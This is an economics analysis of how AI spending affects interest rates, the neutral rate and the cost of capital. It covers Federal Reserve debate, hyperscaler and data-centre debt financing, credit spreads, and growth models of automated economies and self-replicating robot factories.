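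So far, AI spending has not raised total investment much. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that American private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Housing investment and, to a lesser extent, construction of other buildings have fallen as a share of GDP. Horwich concludes that, for now, lower housing investment is offsetting the upward pressure from data centres.

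AI may have raised interest rates even though total investment is flat. Horwich attributes the weakness in housing partly to the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation, which has kept interest rates high and discouraged home building. This frees money for data centres and limits the rise in real rates. But Horwich also says that data centres raise construction costs and may attract money that would have gone into housing. To the extent that data centres outbid home builders for funds, they push up interest rates, which reduces home building and keeps total investment flat.

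Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the fall in home building. If interest rates fell and home building recovered while AI spending kept growing, total investment would jump and put more upward pressure on rates.

AI is also reducing saving by raising stock prices, which leads people to spend more. Between ChatGPT's release and late July 2026, the S&P 500 rose by 80%. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimates that people spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. By Laubach's estimate, that much less saving would add another 0.12 to 0.25 percentage points to long-term real rates. Horwich also reports that the personal saving rate is near a historic low, which is evidence against the idea that fearful workers are saving more.

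McKay's colleague Cristina Arellano thinks AI is pushing the neutral rate up in the short and medium run, but says the effect may be modest because the neutral rate depends more on growth in consumption than on growth in output. Technology makes up only 7% of American consumption, compared with about 15% of output.

### What the spending implies about growth

Capital spending also indicates what companies expect. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, ask how productive AI would have to be for the five companies' spending to break even.

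They begin with the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022. If this only replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25% a year, the companies owned $620 billion of capital. In the model, when AI becomes m times as productive, firms want m times as much AI capital. Between 2024 and 2027, they have to build the extra capital, replace a quarter of the old amount in the first year and replace a quarter of the new amount in each of the next three:

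620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = 2,452

The right-hand side is their total spending over the four years in billions of dollars. The solution is m ≈ 2.7, so productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7 for the investment to pay off. The 2027 estimate accounts for 44% of the total. If spending that year matched 2026, m would be about 2.4.

Wachter and Wachter then assume that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of occurring in 2029 and again in 2030. The last column of the table shows how much the safe real rate rises after 2030, in percentage points, if people are moderately averse to risk:

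| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI share of output | Rise in safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | 0.18 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | 0.37 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | 0.55 |

From share prices, they infer a 4% chance of another jump in each year after 2030. As AI comes to dominate the economy, average growth approaches 7% a year. With γ at 1 and no uncertainty, the Ramsey rule would add five points to the real rate if growth rose from 2% to 7%. The 30-year real yield of 3.24% in mid-November would then have been about −1.8% without AI, which is hard to believe. Either bond investors don't share the companies' optimism, or that optimism affects rates much less than the simple rule implies.

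Wachter and Wachter's model supports the second explanation. Even if AI made up the whole economy, the safe rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, while the premium that investors demand for holding risky assets would rise by about three points. The safe rate would rise so little because people who dislike risk give little weight to a 4% chance of a huge gain in a given year. If they disliked risk less, it would rise by up to two points.

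Faster growth would also make government debt safer, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in American yields. That is roughly the whole rise in the moderate and transformative scenarios, so stable bond yields don't rule out the boom the companies seem to expect.

The half-point estimate leaves out competition for funds. The researchers calculate the size of the jump by assuming that investors around the world will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return. Rates rise in a later part of the model, where households expect to consume more. If saving is scarce, data-centre spending would raise rates further, in addition to the half point.

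The growth figures are less certain than the rate figures. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the companies may be wrong about AI, and that each may be building for a share of the market that they can't all have. Their estimate of 7% growth also starts from the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1%, which leaves out the large amount of cash that companies return by buying back shares. Buybacks raise dividends per share without raising total dividends, so total payouts could grow more slowly than 7% and still justify the same share prices.

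### The rise in neutral-rate estimates since 2020

Estimates of the American neutral rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, both in surveys of professional forecasters and in Christensen and Rudebusch's four models. The models' estimates of the current level differ by about a point, so economists agree more about the rise than about the level.

Most of the rise in the market-based estimates happened between 2021 and 2023. The five companies' capital spending stayed at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023 and didn't rise sharply until 2024. AI investment therefore can't have caused most of the rise in the estimates unless bond investors anticipated the boom.

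Government debt is the other popular explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch examine 52 dates with important news about the federal budget, most of which pointed to larger deficits. Their estimates of the neutral rate rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points in total around these dates, about a fifth of the overall increase. They consider this a generous estimate of the effect of budget news because they counted so many dates. They conclude that the rise is a puzzle, especially since ageing and other long-term trends still seem to be holding the neutral rate down.

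Their evidence on AI is that the estimates fell around the days when companies released new models. This is a poor test of investment demand, because news about data-centre spending often arrives when companies report their earnings. An event study of those earnings dates would be more informative.

Government bond yields had fallen further than the neutral rate before the pandemic, and Rachel's model suggests that perhaps half of their later rise was a return towards it. He also finds that a lasting fear of inflation could raise the neutral rate by about a percentage point, much faster than AI would. Fear of inflation would also fit the timing better than AI, since inflation surged in 2021 and 2022.

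### Inflation and real rates in the Federal Reserve's dispute

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI is a reason to raise or lower interest rates. They disagree partly about inflation and partly about real rates, and the two are easy to confuse because the Fed sets a nominal rate.

Suppose the neutral real rate is 1% and inflation is 3.5%, so the neutral policy rate is 4.5%. If AI lowers costs and brings inflation down to 2%, the neutral policy rate falls to 3%, although the neutral real rate hasn't changed. If AI also raises the neutral real rate to 2%, the neutral policy rate is 4%. The Fed could then cut its rate from 4.5% to 4%, while a company borrowing to build a data centre would pay one percentage point more in real interest.

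Warsh's argument has mostly been about inflation. In a newspaper column in November 2025, before he became chairman, he called AI "a significant disinflationary force", as quoted in Mint's *Will Fed chair Kevin Warsh’s AI optimism put him in a corner*. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, he and Stephen Miran, a former Fed governor, both believe that AI will let the economy produce so much more that the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch take this to imply a lower neutral rate in the long run, but it need not, because the Fed could keep rates lower only while supply grew faster than demand.

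Barr's prediction of more demand for capital and less saving is about real rates. In the same February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) said he had modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate in 2025 because of higher productivity. AI was probably not the main reason for that revision. He traced the faster productivity growth to the pandemic, when firms short of workers invested in labour-saving technology, and said generative AI had so far spread too little to explain much of it.

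Barr accepted that lasting productivity growth would let wages and output grow faster without adding to inflation. He still concluded that the AI boom was unlikely to justify lower policy rates, partly because data centres' demand for energy could raise prices first, as InvestmentNews' *Fed’s Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* reports. That month, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson also warned that spending on data centres could raise inflation temporarily unless monetary policy offset it, according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

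Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May that the right policy depends on whether people expect the productivity boom. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) explains his comparison with the 1990s. In 1995, few people had noticed that productivity was improving, so output could grow without a rush of spending and the Fed could leave rates low. By 1999, everyone expected the boom to continue. Companies invested heavily and shareholders spent their gains before the extra output existed, and the Fed raised rates. Goolsbee fears that the same early spending is happening now.

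The 2026 data support his concern about demand more than the case for falling prices. None of the three measures of economy-wide productivity in Horwich's article shows a boom, and software prices have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, calculates that output per hour grew about 2% in the year to the second quarter, only slightly above its 2004–2019 trend. Data centres have also pushed up the cost of chips and electronic components. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. But a rise in the relative price of phones does not necessarily lead to general inflation, and higher productivity could still lower costs in a few years.

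Warsh has moved closer to his critics' position. In August he told the Fed's annual conference at Jackson Hole that the era of too much saving and too few investment opportunities was over. Warsh (2026) also said in *In Our Time* that AI probably accounted for more than half of the year's growth in business investment and that financial conditions were hard to call restrictive. The Fed raised rates in September. In October he acknowledged that AI was raising demand before it raised supply, though he still expected the supply effect to be larger in the medium term.

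Warsh then offered a reason why rates might not have to rise much further. At his press conference on 28 October, he said he doubted that AI companies would ignore borrowing costs, and he pointed to a jump in those costs for some riskier companies since the September increase. Many economists believed that AI companies expected returns so high that borrowing costs would not deter them, which would leave housing and small businesses to bear the whole burden of higher rates. Hindustan Times' *The Fed’s AI Puzzle* notes that if Warsh is right, the Fed could cool the economy with fewer increases.

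On 16 November Warsh said AI could keep growth substantially above its long-run average. Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth is a reason to expect a higher neutral real rate, even if inflation falls. Klein draws a similar lesson from the 1990s, when he thinks real rates may have needed to rise by more than the fall in expected inflation. Warsh did not mention inflation in the speech, although it had accelerated in October and many of his colleagues had signalled support for further rate increases. Investors went into the December meeting expecting another increase.

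Another Fed rate increase would not settle whether the neutral rate has risen. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, by the president of the St. Louis Fed, argues that the real policy rate is below what Fed officials consider neutral in the long run, while inflation is well above target. The Fed would then have reason to raise rates even if AI had left the neutral rate unchanged. But if the Fed held the real policy rate well above the old estimates of the neutral rate for a year or two, and unemployment stayed low and inflation settled at 2%, the neutral rate would probably be higher than economists thought.

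## What builders of AI infrastructure pay for capital

Builders of AI infrastructure pay a premium for risk on top of the safe rate. The premium on debt is the credit spread, and the premium on equity is larger because lenders get paid before shareholders. A firm's weighted cost of capital therefore depends on how much of its money it borrows:

cost of capital = debt share × (safe rate + credit spread) + equity share × (safe rate + equity premium)

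### Two builders compared

The ten-year Treasury yield was 4.92% on 24 November 2026, according to *Tech-Anleihen* (2026), a market note from aktiencheck.de. The table applies that rate to two hypothetical builders.

| | Cash-rich technology firm | Indebted data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of debt in its funding | 10% | 75% |
| Safe rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Credit spread | 1.1 points | 6.1 points |
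| Cost of debt | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Equity premium | 5 points | 12 points |
| Cost of equity | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| Weighted cost of capital | 9.5% | 12.5% |

Borrowing costs are close to what companies paid in November. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* gives an average yield of about 6% on the bonds of technology companies with good credit ratings. Volta, a "neocloud" (a company that rents out AI chips), had to offer more than 11% on a $5 billion loan.

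The debt shares and equity premiums are assumptions, because nobody can observe the return shareholders require. The cash-rich firm's premium could well be lower than 5 points. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the premium on American shares was well below its historical average in the spring. With a premium of 3 points, the firm's cost of capital would be 7.7%.

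Subtracting roughly two points of expected inflation from these nominal rates leaves real costs of about 7.5% and 10.5%. These figures are before tax. American companies can deduct interest, which would save the operator up to 1.7 points, but only once it has taxable profits.

Debt is cheaper than equity for both builders, but the one with more debt pays a higher overall rate for capital. Its business is riskier even without the debt, and each extra dollar it borrows makes both its debt and its shares riskier. The 11% is the rate the operator promises to pay, and lenders expect to earn less because it might default. If it has a 4% chance of defaulting each year and lenders would lose half their money in a default, their expected return is about 9%.

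Reinvested profits also have a cost, because shareholders could have invested the money elsewhere. When a cash-rich firm starts to borrow, it replaces equity that costs 9.9% with debt that costs 6%. But borrowing exposes its shareholders to more risk, so they should require a higher return, and the firm saves much less than the difference between the two rates.

### From profits to bonds

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which bankers call hyperscalers, used to pay for much of their investment out of profits and had less debt than most companies. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) explain in *Financing the AI boom* that AI spending has grown too large for these companies to keep relying on profits.

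In July, Goldman Sachs expected the five companies to spend about $750 billion on capital projects in 2026 and to take in about $778 billion from their operations, according to CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026). That would leave about $28 billion for dividends, share buybacks and everything else. Goldman expected them to borrow an amount equal to about a third of their capital spending.

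Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $108 billion of bonds in all of 2025 and $194 billion in 2026 up to 7 July. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or around 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024.

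Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), writing for the business school IESE, give a much higher figure of about 30%. They count only dollar bonds and measure net supply, which subtracts the bonds that companies repay. Hyperscalers have few old bonds to repay, so almost all the bonds they sell add to the total that investors must hold.

Most of the bonds from 2025 mature in more than five years, and Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). A server that loses a quarter of its value each year is worth about 6% of its original price after ten years. Investors who buy such long bonds are therefore relying far more on Alphabet's search and advertising profits, or on businesses it hasn't started yet, than on the equipment their money buys.

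### Private credit and project vehicles

Private credit funds lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans until they mature. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies by the end of 2025, almost 8% of the funds' total lending. The average loan to these companies was $169 million for 4.7 years, at an interest rate 6.2 percentage points above a short-term benchmark, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers.

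These averages are a loose guide to data-centre loans, because the researchers' definition of AI companies includes firms in "big data" and cloud technology. The researchers also see a contradiction between ordinary loan spreads and very high share prices, and suggest that either lenders are too relaxed or shareholders are too hopeful. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. A lender gets the same interest however well a company does, so a company with a small chance of enormous profits can have valuable shares and still be an average credit risk.

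Hyperscalers also borrow without putting the debt on their own balance sheets. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement:

1. A new company, often a joint venture, builds or buys the data centre.
2. Several investors put in equity, and the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake.
3. The new company borrows the rest from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions.
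4. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing power, and sometimes adds a guarantee. Its rent pays the lenders.

Suppose the new company borrows $8 billion at 7%. The hyperscaler doesn't report the debt, but its rent has to cover $560 million of interest a year, plus repayments, even if AI turns out to be unprofitable. The Bank for International Settlements calls this "shadow borrowing".

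Such deals are meant to protect the hyperscalers' credit ratings, but one rating agency has begun to count guarantees for weaker companies as part of the hyperscalers' debt, according to FI Desk's *Ratings & Analysis*. The agency expects the hyperscalers' cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028 and warns that their ratings could be at risk if it doesn't. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

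### Why yields rose in 2026

For the strongest borrowers, most of the increase in borrowing costs came from a general rise in interest rates. The average yield on highly rated technology bonds rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the year to November. American corporate bond yields as a whole rose by about 1.2 points between January and early October, to 5.97%, according to *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, 2026).

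Credit spreads can't explain much of that. *Tech-Anleihen* cites a Reuters analysis from September that put the average spread for highly rated companies at 0.78 points. Even if the spread had been zero in January, its increase would account for less than two thirds of the rise. The spread was probably close to its September level throughout, since investors were already calling spreads historically narrow in the spring.

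The large supply of bonds added a smaller amount. The median spread on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about 0.1 points higher in 2026 than in 2025 at every maturity CNA lists. For bonds of more than 20 years, it rose from 1.09 to 1.18 points. The clearest evidence that supply was the cause comes from July, when Amazon sold another $25 billion of bonds and the spread on a 30-year bond it had issued earlier in the year widened by about 0.2 points. The extra debt may have made Amazon slightly riskier, but hardly enough to explain a change of that size.

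From 2012 to 2025, technology companies borrowed at lower rates than the average highly rated borrower, but by mid-November 2026 they were paying 0.15 percentage points more. *Tech-Anleihen* cites these figures from the Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter.

Data-centre landlords have fared worse. The highest-rated bonds that pay investors out of data-centre rents yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and close to 7% by November, according to Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley. Higher rates probably explain more than half of that rise of about two percentage points, with supply and doubts about the projects explaining the rest. Landlords often can't pass on the extra cost because their tenants have signed long leases at fixed rents.

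### Deals that sold and deals that stalled

Early in the year, large companies could sell almost as many bonds as they wanted. Amazon raised about $54 billion in March, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), and investors ordered about 3.4 times as many of its dollar bonds as it sold. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Investors Show Signs of Fatigue After $300 Billion Binge* reports that Meta drew $96 billion of orders in April for a sale of up to $25 billion. Both companies had very large profits, and investors didn't yet own much of their debt.

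By July, orders for Amazon's bonds had dropped to 1.6 times the amount on sale. Amazon's business hadn't weakened, so the most likely reason is the supply of bonds. Lenders limit how much they will lend to one borrower or industry, and once they reach that limit, a higher yield may not persuade them to lend more. Bloomberg reported in November that a large European bank was approaching its limit for lending to the technology sector. Some insurers that share the risk on data-centre loans had reached their limits months earlier.

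QTS, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, ran into the same problem in November. It cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*. Some investors already held a lot of its debt, and others wanted a higher yield than it would pay. QTS sold seven-year notes yielding 2.45 percentage points above benchmark rates and dropped the rest of the sale. It had planned to use the money to replace a bank loan, which it can keep, so the smaller sale didn't force it to give up a building.

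Doubt about the borrower matters more for weaker companies. In December 2025, Oracle's main financial partner declined to fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan because of Oracle's growing debt and AI spending, according to Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025). Other investors were still willing to consider investing in the state, and by April they had been offered $14 billion of bonds for an Oracle data centre there.

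Two smaller operators failed to sell bonds in the Nordic market in July. PolarDC had raised €800 million there in May, but Prime Data Centers shelved a $500 million sale when investors rejected its terms, and Pure Data Centres replaced a planned €1 billion bond with bank loans. Bloomberg's *AI Borrowers Are Pushing a Niche Credit Market to Its Limits* reports that investors struggled to judge the new borrowers and some were put off by how little of Pure's revenue came from AI. Pure said the bank loans had better terms.

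Lenders' doubts grew in the autumn. Oracle sought the right to defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico was late, and investors became confused about OpenAI's revenue forecasts. The shares and bonds of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, then fell sharply. Lenders to a single data centre depend on its rent, and some contracts let the tenant leave if construction runs 180 days late. By November, at least 18 data-centre financings in the riskier part of the debt market had double-digit yields. Volta's deal was one of the new ones that had to offer higher yields.

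Higher rates and doubts about borrowers can also reinforce each other. Firmus, a data-centre company with about $30 billion of debt, hoped to raise $5 billion by listing on the Australian stock market. The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026) reports that its listing was one of several that companies cancelled or paused in October. Investors doubted Firmus's revenue forecasts, and Treasury yields had just risen faster than in any other quarter this century. If Firmus had to refinance all its debt, each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $300 million a year.

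Yields understate how much terms have tightened. Since at least April, more borrowers have agreed to repay part of their debt early, accept limits on building costs or find a guarantor. These promises hold yields down because they protect lenders, but they leave builders with less freedom or less cash.

### AI developers and their guarantors

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money far more than the hyperscalers do. OpenAI expects annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of 2026, before costs, while the hyperscalers' $778 billion is what remains after operating costs. If lenders stopped lending, a hyperscaler could still build from its profits, though more slowly, while a developer would need new shareholders or help from its suppliers.

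Suppliers already help AI companies raise a good deal of capital. The chip designer Broadcom has been raising $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic and other companies, and in October it was planning another large deal for OpenAI. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counts 14 such circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and committed $1.4 trillion of future revenue in exchange.

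Suppose a developer would pay 12% to borrow alone, but 7% if a chipmaker guarantees the loan. The developer borrows at the lower rate, and the chipmaker sells more chips. But if the developer fails, the chipmaker both loses a customer and has to repay the loan. The guarantee can lower the total cost of financing if the chipmaker knows the developer better than lenders do, or could find another user for the chips. Otherwise it mostly moves the risk to the chipmaker's lenders and shareholders.

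The price of default insurance suggests that investors have noticed the transfer. In the autumn, the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX rose to levels more typical of companies with poor credit ratings, and the cost for Nvidia and Meta reached record highs. SpaceX could still borrow. In November it completed a $32 billion off-balance-sheet deal to pay for access to chips.

### Costs for other borrowers

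Companies usually sell fewer bonds when yields rise, which gives investors time to absorb what they have bought. Vossos reports that this pattern held for a decade until 2025 and reversed in 2026, because AI companies kept borrowing as yields climbed. Other firms held back. In one week of October, companies sold only $11.4 billion of bonds in the United States, although dealers had expected at least $25 billion.

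This doesn't show that AI companies' borrowing made borrowing more expensive for everyone else. Governments were also borrowing more, and the conflict with Iran had raised fears of inflation. The average credit spread for highly rated companies was still narrow in September, when AI-linked companies paid a spread of about 1.15 points. Investors told Reuters there were too few bonds from other companies to meet demand. If AI has raised borrowing costs for ordinary firms with good credit, it has probably done so by raising the safe rate that everyone pays.

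Researchers at AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, found that hyperscalers' bond announcements raised ten-year Treasury yields by nearly 4 basis points, according to Newsroom America. They attribute the rise partly to news about AI investment and partly to the supply of long-term debt. An investor who has just bought a 30-year Amazon bond has less room in their portfolio for long-term Treasury bonds and wants a lower price to buy them, which means a higher yield.

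If 4 basis points is the total effect, it adds only about $160 a year to the interest on a $400,000 mortgage. If each announcement adds 4 basis points and the increases last, ten announcements would add 0.4 percentage points, close to the 0.45 points that Laubach's estimate for government deficits implies. But part of the effect may fade. The investment firm Sage Advisory has noticed that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds widen with each very large sale and then partly narrow again.

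The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says only that AI investment "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates". It attributes most of the recent rise in British government yields to expectations of higher policy rates, which it traces to energy prices and resilient growth. AI borrowing could also affect smaller companies through private credit funds, which lend to many of them as well as to data-centre builders. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that if those builders and other borrowers all drew on promised credit at once, the funds could run short of cash and cut lending to the companies that need it most.

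## How a rising cost of capital could slow the first years of buildout

Technology companies paid more for capital in 2026 than in 2025 but built far more. Good investment opportunities raise both construction and interest rates, so the two often rise together. A high rate slows the buildout only if something other than better projects raised it, or if it rises more than the returns on those projects.

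### Better projects or less saving

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, predicted in Bloomberg Opinion's *AI Could Have A Surprising Effect On Interest Rates* (2024) that AI would raise real rates for a considerable time. He argued that AI would make capital more productive, so firms would want more chips, power plants and buildings, but saving probably wouldn't grow in proportion, at least at first. He thought human-level AI could plausibly raise investment by 5% of American GDP or more. If borrowing 5% of GDP for AI affected rates as much as Laubach estimated for government deficits, long-term real rates would rise by about 1.25 percentage points.

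A rise of this kind doesn't stop the projects whose higher returns caused it. If AI raises the return on a data centre from 10% to 20% while the cost of capital rises from 8% to 10%, the data centre becomes a better investment. But projects whose returns haven't improved can become unprofitable, and some of them may be part of the buildout. A robot factory that earns 9% in its early years is worth building when capital costs 8% but not when it costs 10%.

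Now suppose households expect AI to make them rich, so they save less and the cost of capital rises from 8% to 10%. The data centre still earns 10%, so it only breaks even, and the robot factory loses money. In the hypothetical economy described earlier, better projects alone raised investment from $110 billion to $120 billion, and a fall in saving then brought it back to $110 billion.

Interest rates can also rise before returns do. If lenders expect a boom to begin in 2035, twenty-year loans become more expensive straight away. A power plant may still be worth building if its owner can raise prices during the boom, but it may not be if the owner has agreed to sell the electricity at a fixed price for twenty years.

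Investors who overestimate what capital will earn, as in Caballero's model, have a similar effect. If the rate is 7%, a builder who correctly expects to earn 5% can't compete for funds with builders who wrongly expect 8%.

### The growth formula

Rearranged, and without the terms for extinction and uncertainty, the Ramsey rule gives the growth that goes with a certain return on capital:

g = (R − ρ)/γ

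Here R is the real return on capital after wear and tear, ρ is impatience and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. R takes the place of the bond rate because, without risk, people hold both bonds and capital only if they pay the same. (The two differ in Maresca's model of a race for wealth, where capital also brings a claim on future AI labour.)

The formula is most useful for an economy in which machines can do all the work. Returns no longer fall for lack of workers there, and might stay at 30% however much capital there is. Growth then depends on how much of their income people are willing to reinvest. With impatience of 1% a year, the formula gives these growth rates:

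| Return on capital | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 29% | 14.5% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 59% | 29.5% | 11.8% |

At a return of 30%, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts growth from 29% to 14.5%, because people consume more now and invest less. The economy then takes about 16 years to grow tenfold instead of 8.

If capital doesn't wear out, these figures imply that people reinvest 48% of output when γ is 2 and 97% when it is 1. No country has saved anything close to 97%, so a 30% return would be unlikely to produce 29% growth if the saving had to come from ordinary households.

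The real interest rate is 30% in both cases because the technology fixes it, so an observer watching only the bond market could not tell a fast buildout from a slow one. But if returns fall as firms build more, lower saving makes capital scarcer and raises the rate.

Fear of extinction acts like impatience here too. A 2% yearly risk of extinction lowers growth by two percentage points if γ is 1 and by one point if γ is 2, which is small compared with the effect of γ itself.

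### How growth models treat saving

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume a saving rate and calculate the growth that follows. In one of their models, AI can replace human workers, and the computing power for each AI worker costs $15,000. Output grows at about 1.5 times the saving rate, so an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 30% a year. Western countries have saved that much in the past. If computers and machinery lost about 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to save about 40% to grow as fast, as some East Asian countries have done.

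They mention that AI could increase saving by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot, or reduce it through consumption smoothing, but they don't calculate either effect. In their model, each dollar of capital produces about $1.50 of output a year, a return of 150% before wear and tear. The growth formula roughly implies that at this return, even people with a γ of nearly 5 would choose to save enough for 30% growth.

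That result depends on AI workers being cheap. Estimates of the computing power of the human brain vary widely, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth looks unlikely at current hardware prices if the high estimates are right. In that case, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the return would fall to about 30%. The economy would have to save everything to grow by 30% a year, and people with a γ of 2 would choose less than half that growth.

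Consumption smoothing is a bigger obstacle while AI labour is expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing power halves every two and a half years. At that pace, the cost of an AI worker would take about eight years to fall from $150,000 to $15,000.

The paper also tests what happens if spending takes time to turn into working machines. With an average delay of 3.3 years, growth falls from 30% to about 18.5%. The paper describes this effect as minor compared with the uncertainty about its other assumptions. But getting back to 30% would require doubling the saving rate to 40%, so construction delays make the supply of saving more important.

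*GATE* (2025), a model that Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues built at the research institute Epoch AI, calculates saving instead of assuming it. Each year, a benevolent planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research to maximize the total benefit from present and future consumption. With the default values of 1.45 for γ and 5% a year for impatience, a 30% return on capital would make consumption per person grow by about 17% a year.

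In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The world saves about 27% of its output, so almost all of its saving would have gone to AI. If the $25 trillion had come entirely from consumption, consumption would have had to fall by about 31%. If it then returned to its old level after two years, people with the model's default preferences would accept the cut only if their savings earned about 32% a year after inflation.

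A planner can order such a cut, but in a market it would require many of the world's households to believe the forecast and trust that they would share in the gains. Potlogea and Ho discuss several reasons why actual investment is so much lower, including uncertainty about what AI can automate, possible regulation and taxes, and benefits that AI companies can't capture. They don't mention the cost of capital, which is easy to overlook in a model where nobody borrows.

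When Potlogea and Ho allow for uncaptured benefits and investor uncertainty, the planner still invests about 15% of world output in AI. But they consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative results. The $25 trillion figure is therefore evidence that AI could justify far more investment, but weaker evidence that savers would provide the money.

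### How quickly a robot factory has to copy itself

A factory that makes all the robots and machines needed for another factory like itself can grow like a savings account. If its capital doubles every T years, its value grows at a continuous rate of 0.69/T, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. An investor makes money only if this rate is above the cost of capital, r. The longest doubling time that pays is therefore:

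T = 0.69/r

The last column of the table shows an investor who borrows $100 million and puts it into a factory that doubles in value every eight years. After five years, the investment is worth $154 million, and the investor has to repay the $100 million with interest.

| Real cost of capital | Longest doubling time that pays | Profit on an eight-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9 years | $26 million |
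| 10% | 6.9 years | −$11 million |
| 15% | 4.6 years | −$57 million |
| 30% | 2.3 years | −$294 million |

The formula assumes that the doubling time already accounts for worn-out equipment and the cost of materials and energy, that the cost of capital includes a risk premium, and that new factories are worth as much as the first one. The last assumption may not hold if robots become cheaper. If the price of robots and factories falls by 10% a year and capital costs 10%, growth in the number of factories has to offset both, and the longest doubling time at which the investment pays off drops from 6.9 years to about 3.5.

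Because robots wear out, a fleet that can sustain its own growth may still be unprofitable. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) compares the rate at which robots build new robots with the rate at which old ones retire. If robots build faster than they retire, their population can grow without human help. A fleet that each year builds new robots equal to 15% of its numbers and retires 10% grows by 5% a year, but it covers its cost of capital only if that cost is below 5%. If the cost were 10%, the fleet would have to build at least twice as many robots as it retires.

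In the paper's model, robots can get better at building robots as their numbers grow. A fleet too small to sustain itself could therefore become self-sustaining once it passes a critical size, if someone funds it until then. The cost of capital matters most during this early period.

High interest rates would do little to slow a mature robot economy. Using US data on what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested half of what it produced. If prices stayed the same, investment in expansion would be profitable at a cost of capital of up to 69% with a one-year doubling time, and up to 42% with a 20-month doubling time.

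The first factories will probably double much more slowly, because they will depend on scarce machine tools, human technicians and parts from outside suppliers. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the cash-rich technology firm had a real cost of capital of about 7.5%, and the indebted operator had one of about 10.5%. At those rates, a factory is worth building only if it doubles within 9.2 years for the technology firm or 6.6 years for the operator. A factory that doubles every eight years would therefore be worth building for the technology firm but not for the operator.

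Investors might still accept losses on the first factory if it taught them to build better ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that industry, unlike biology, can bear a large short-term cost to build something that allows faster replication later. The cost of capital limits how large a short-term loss investors will accept for that later gain.

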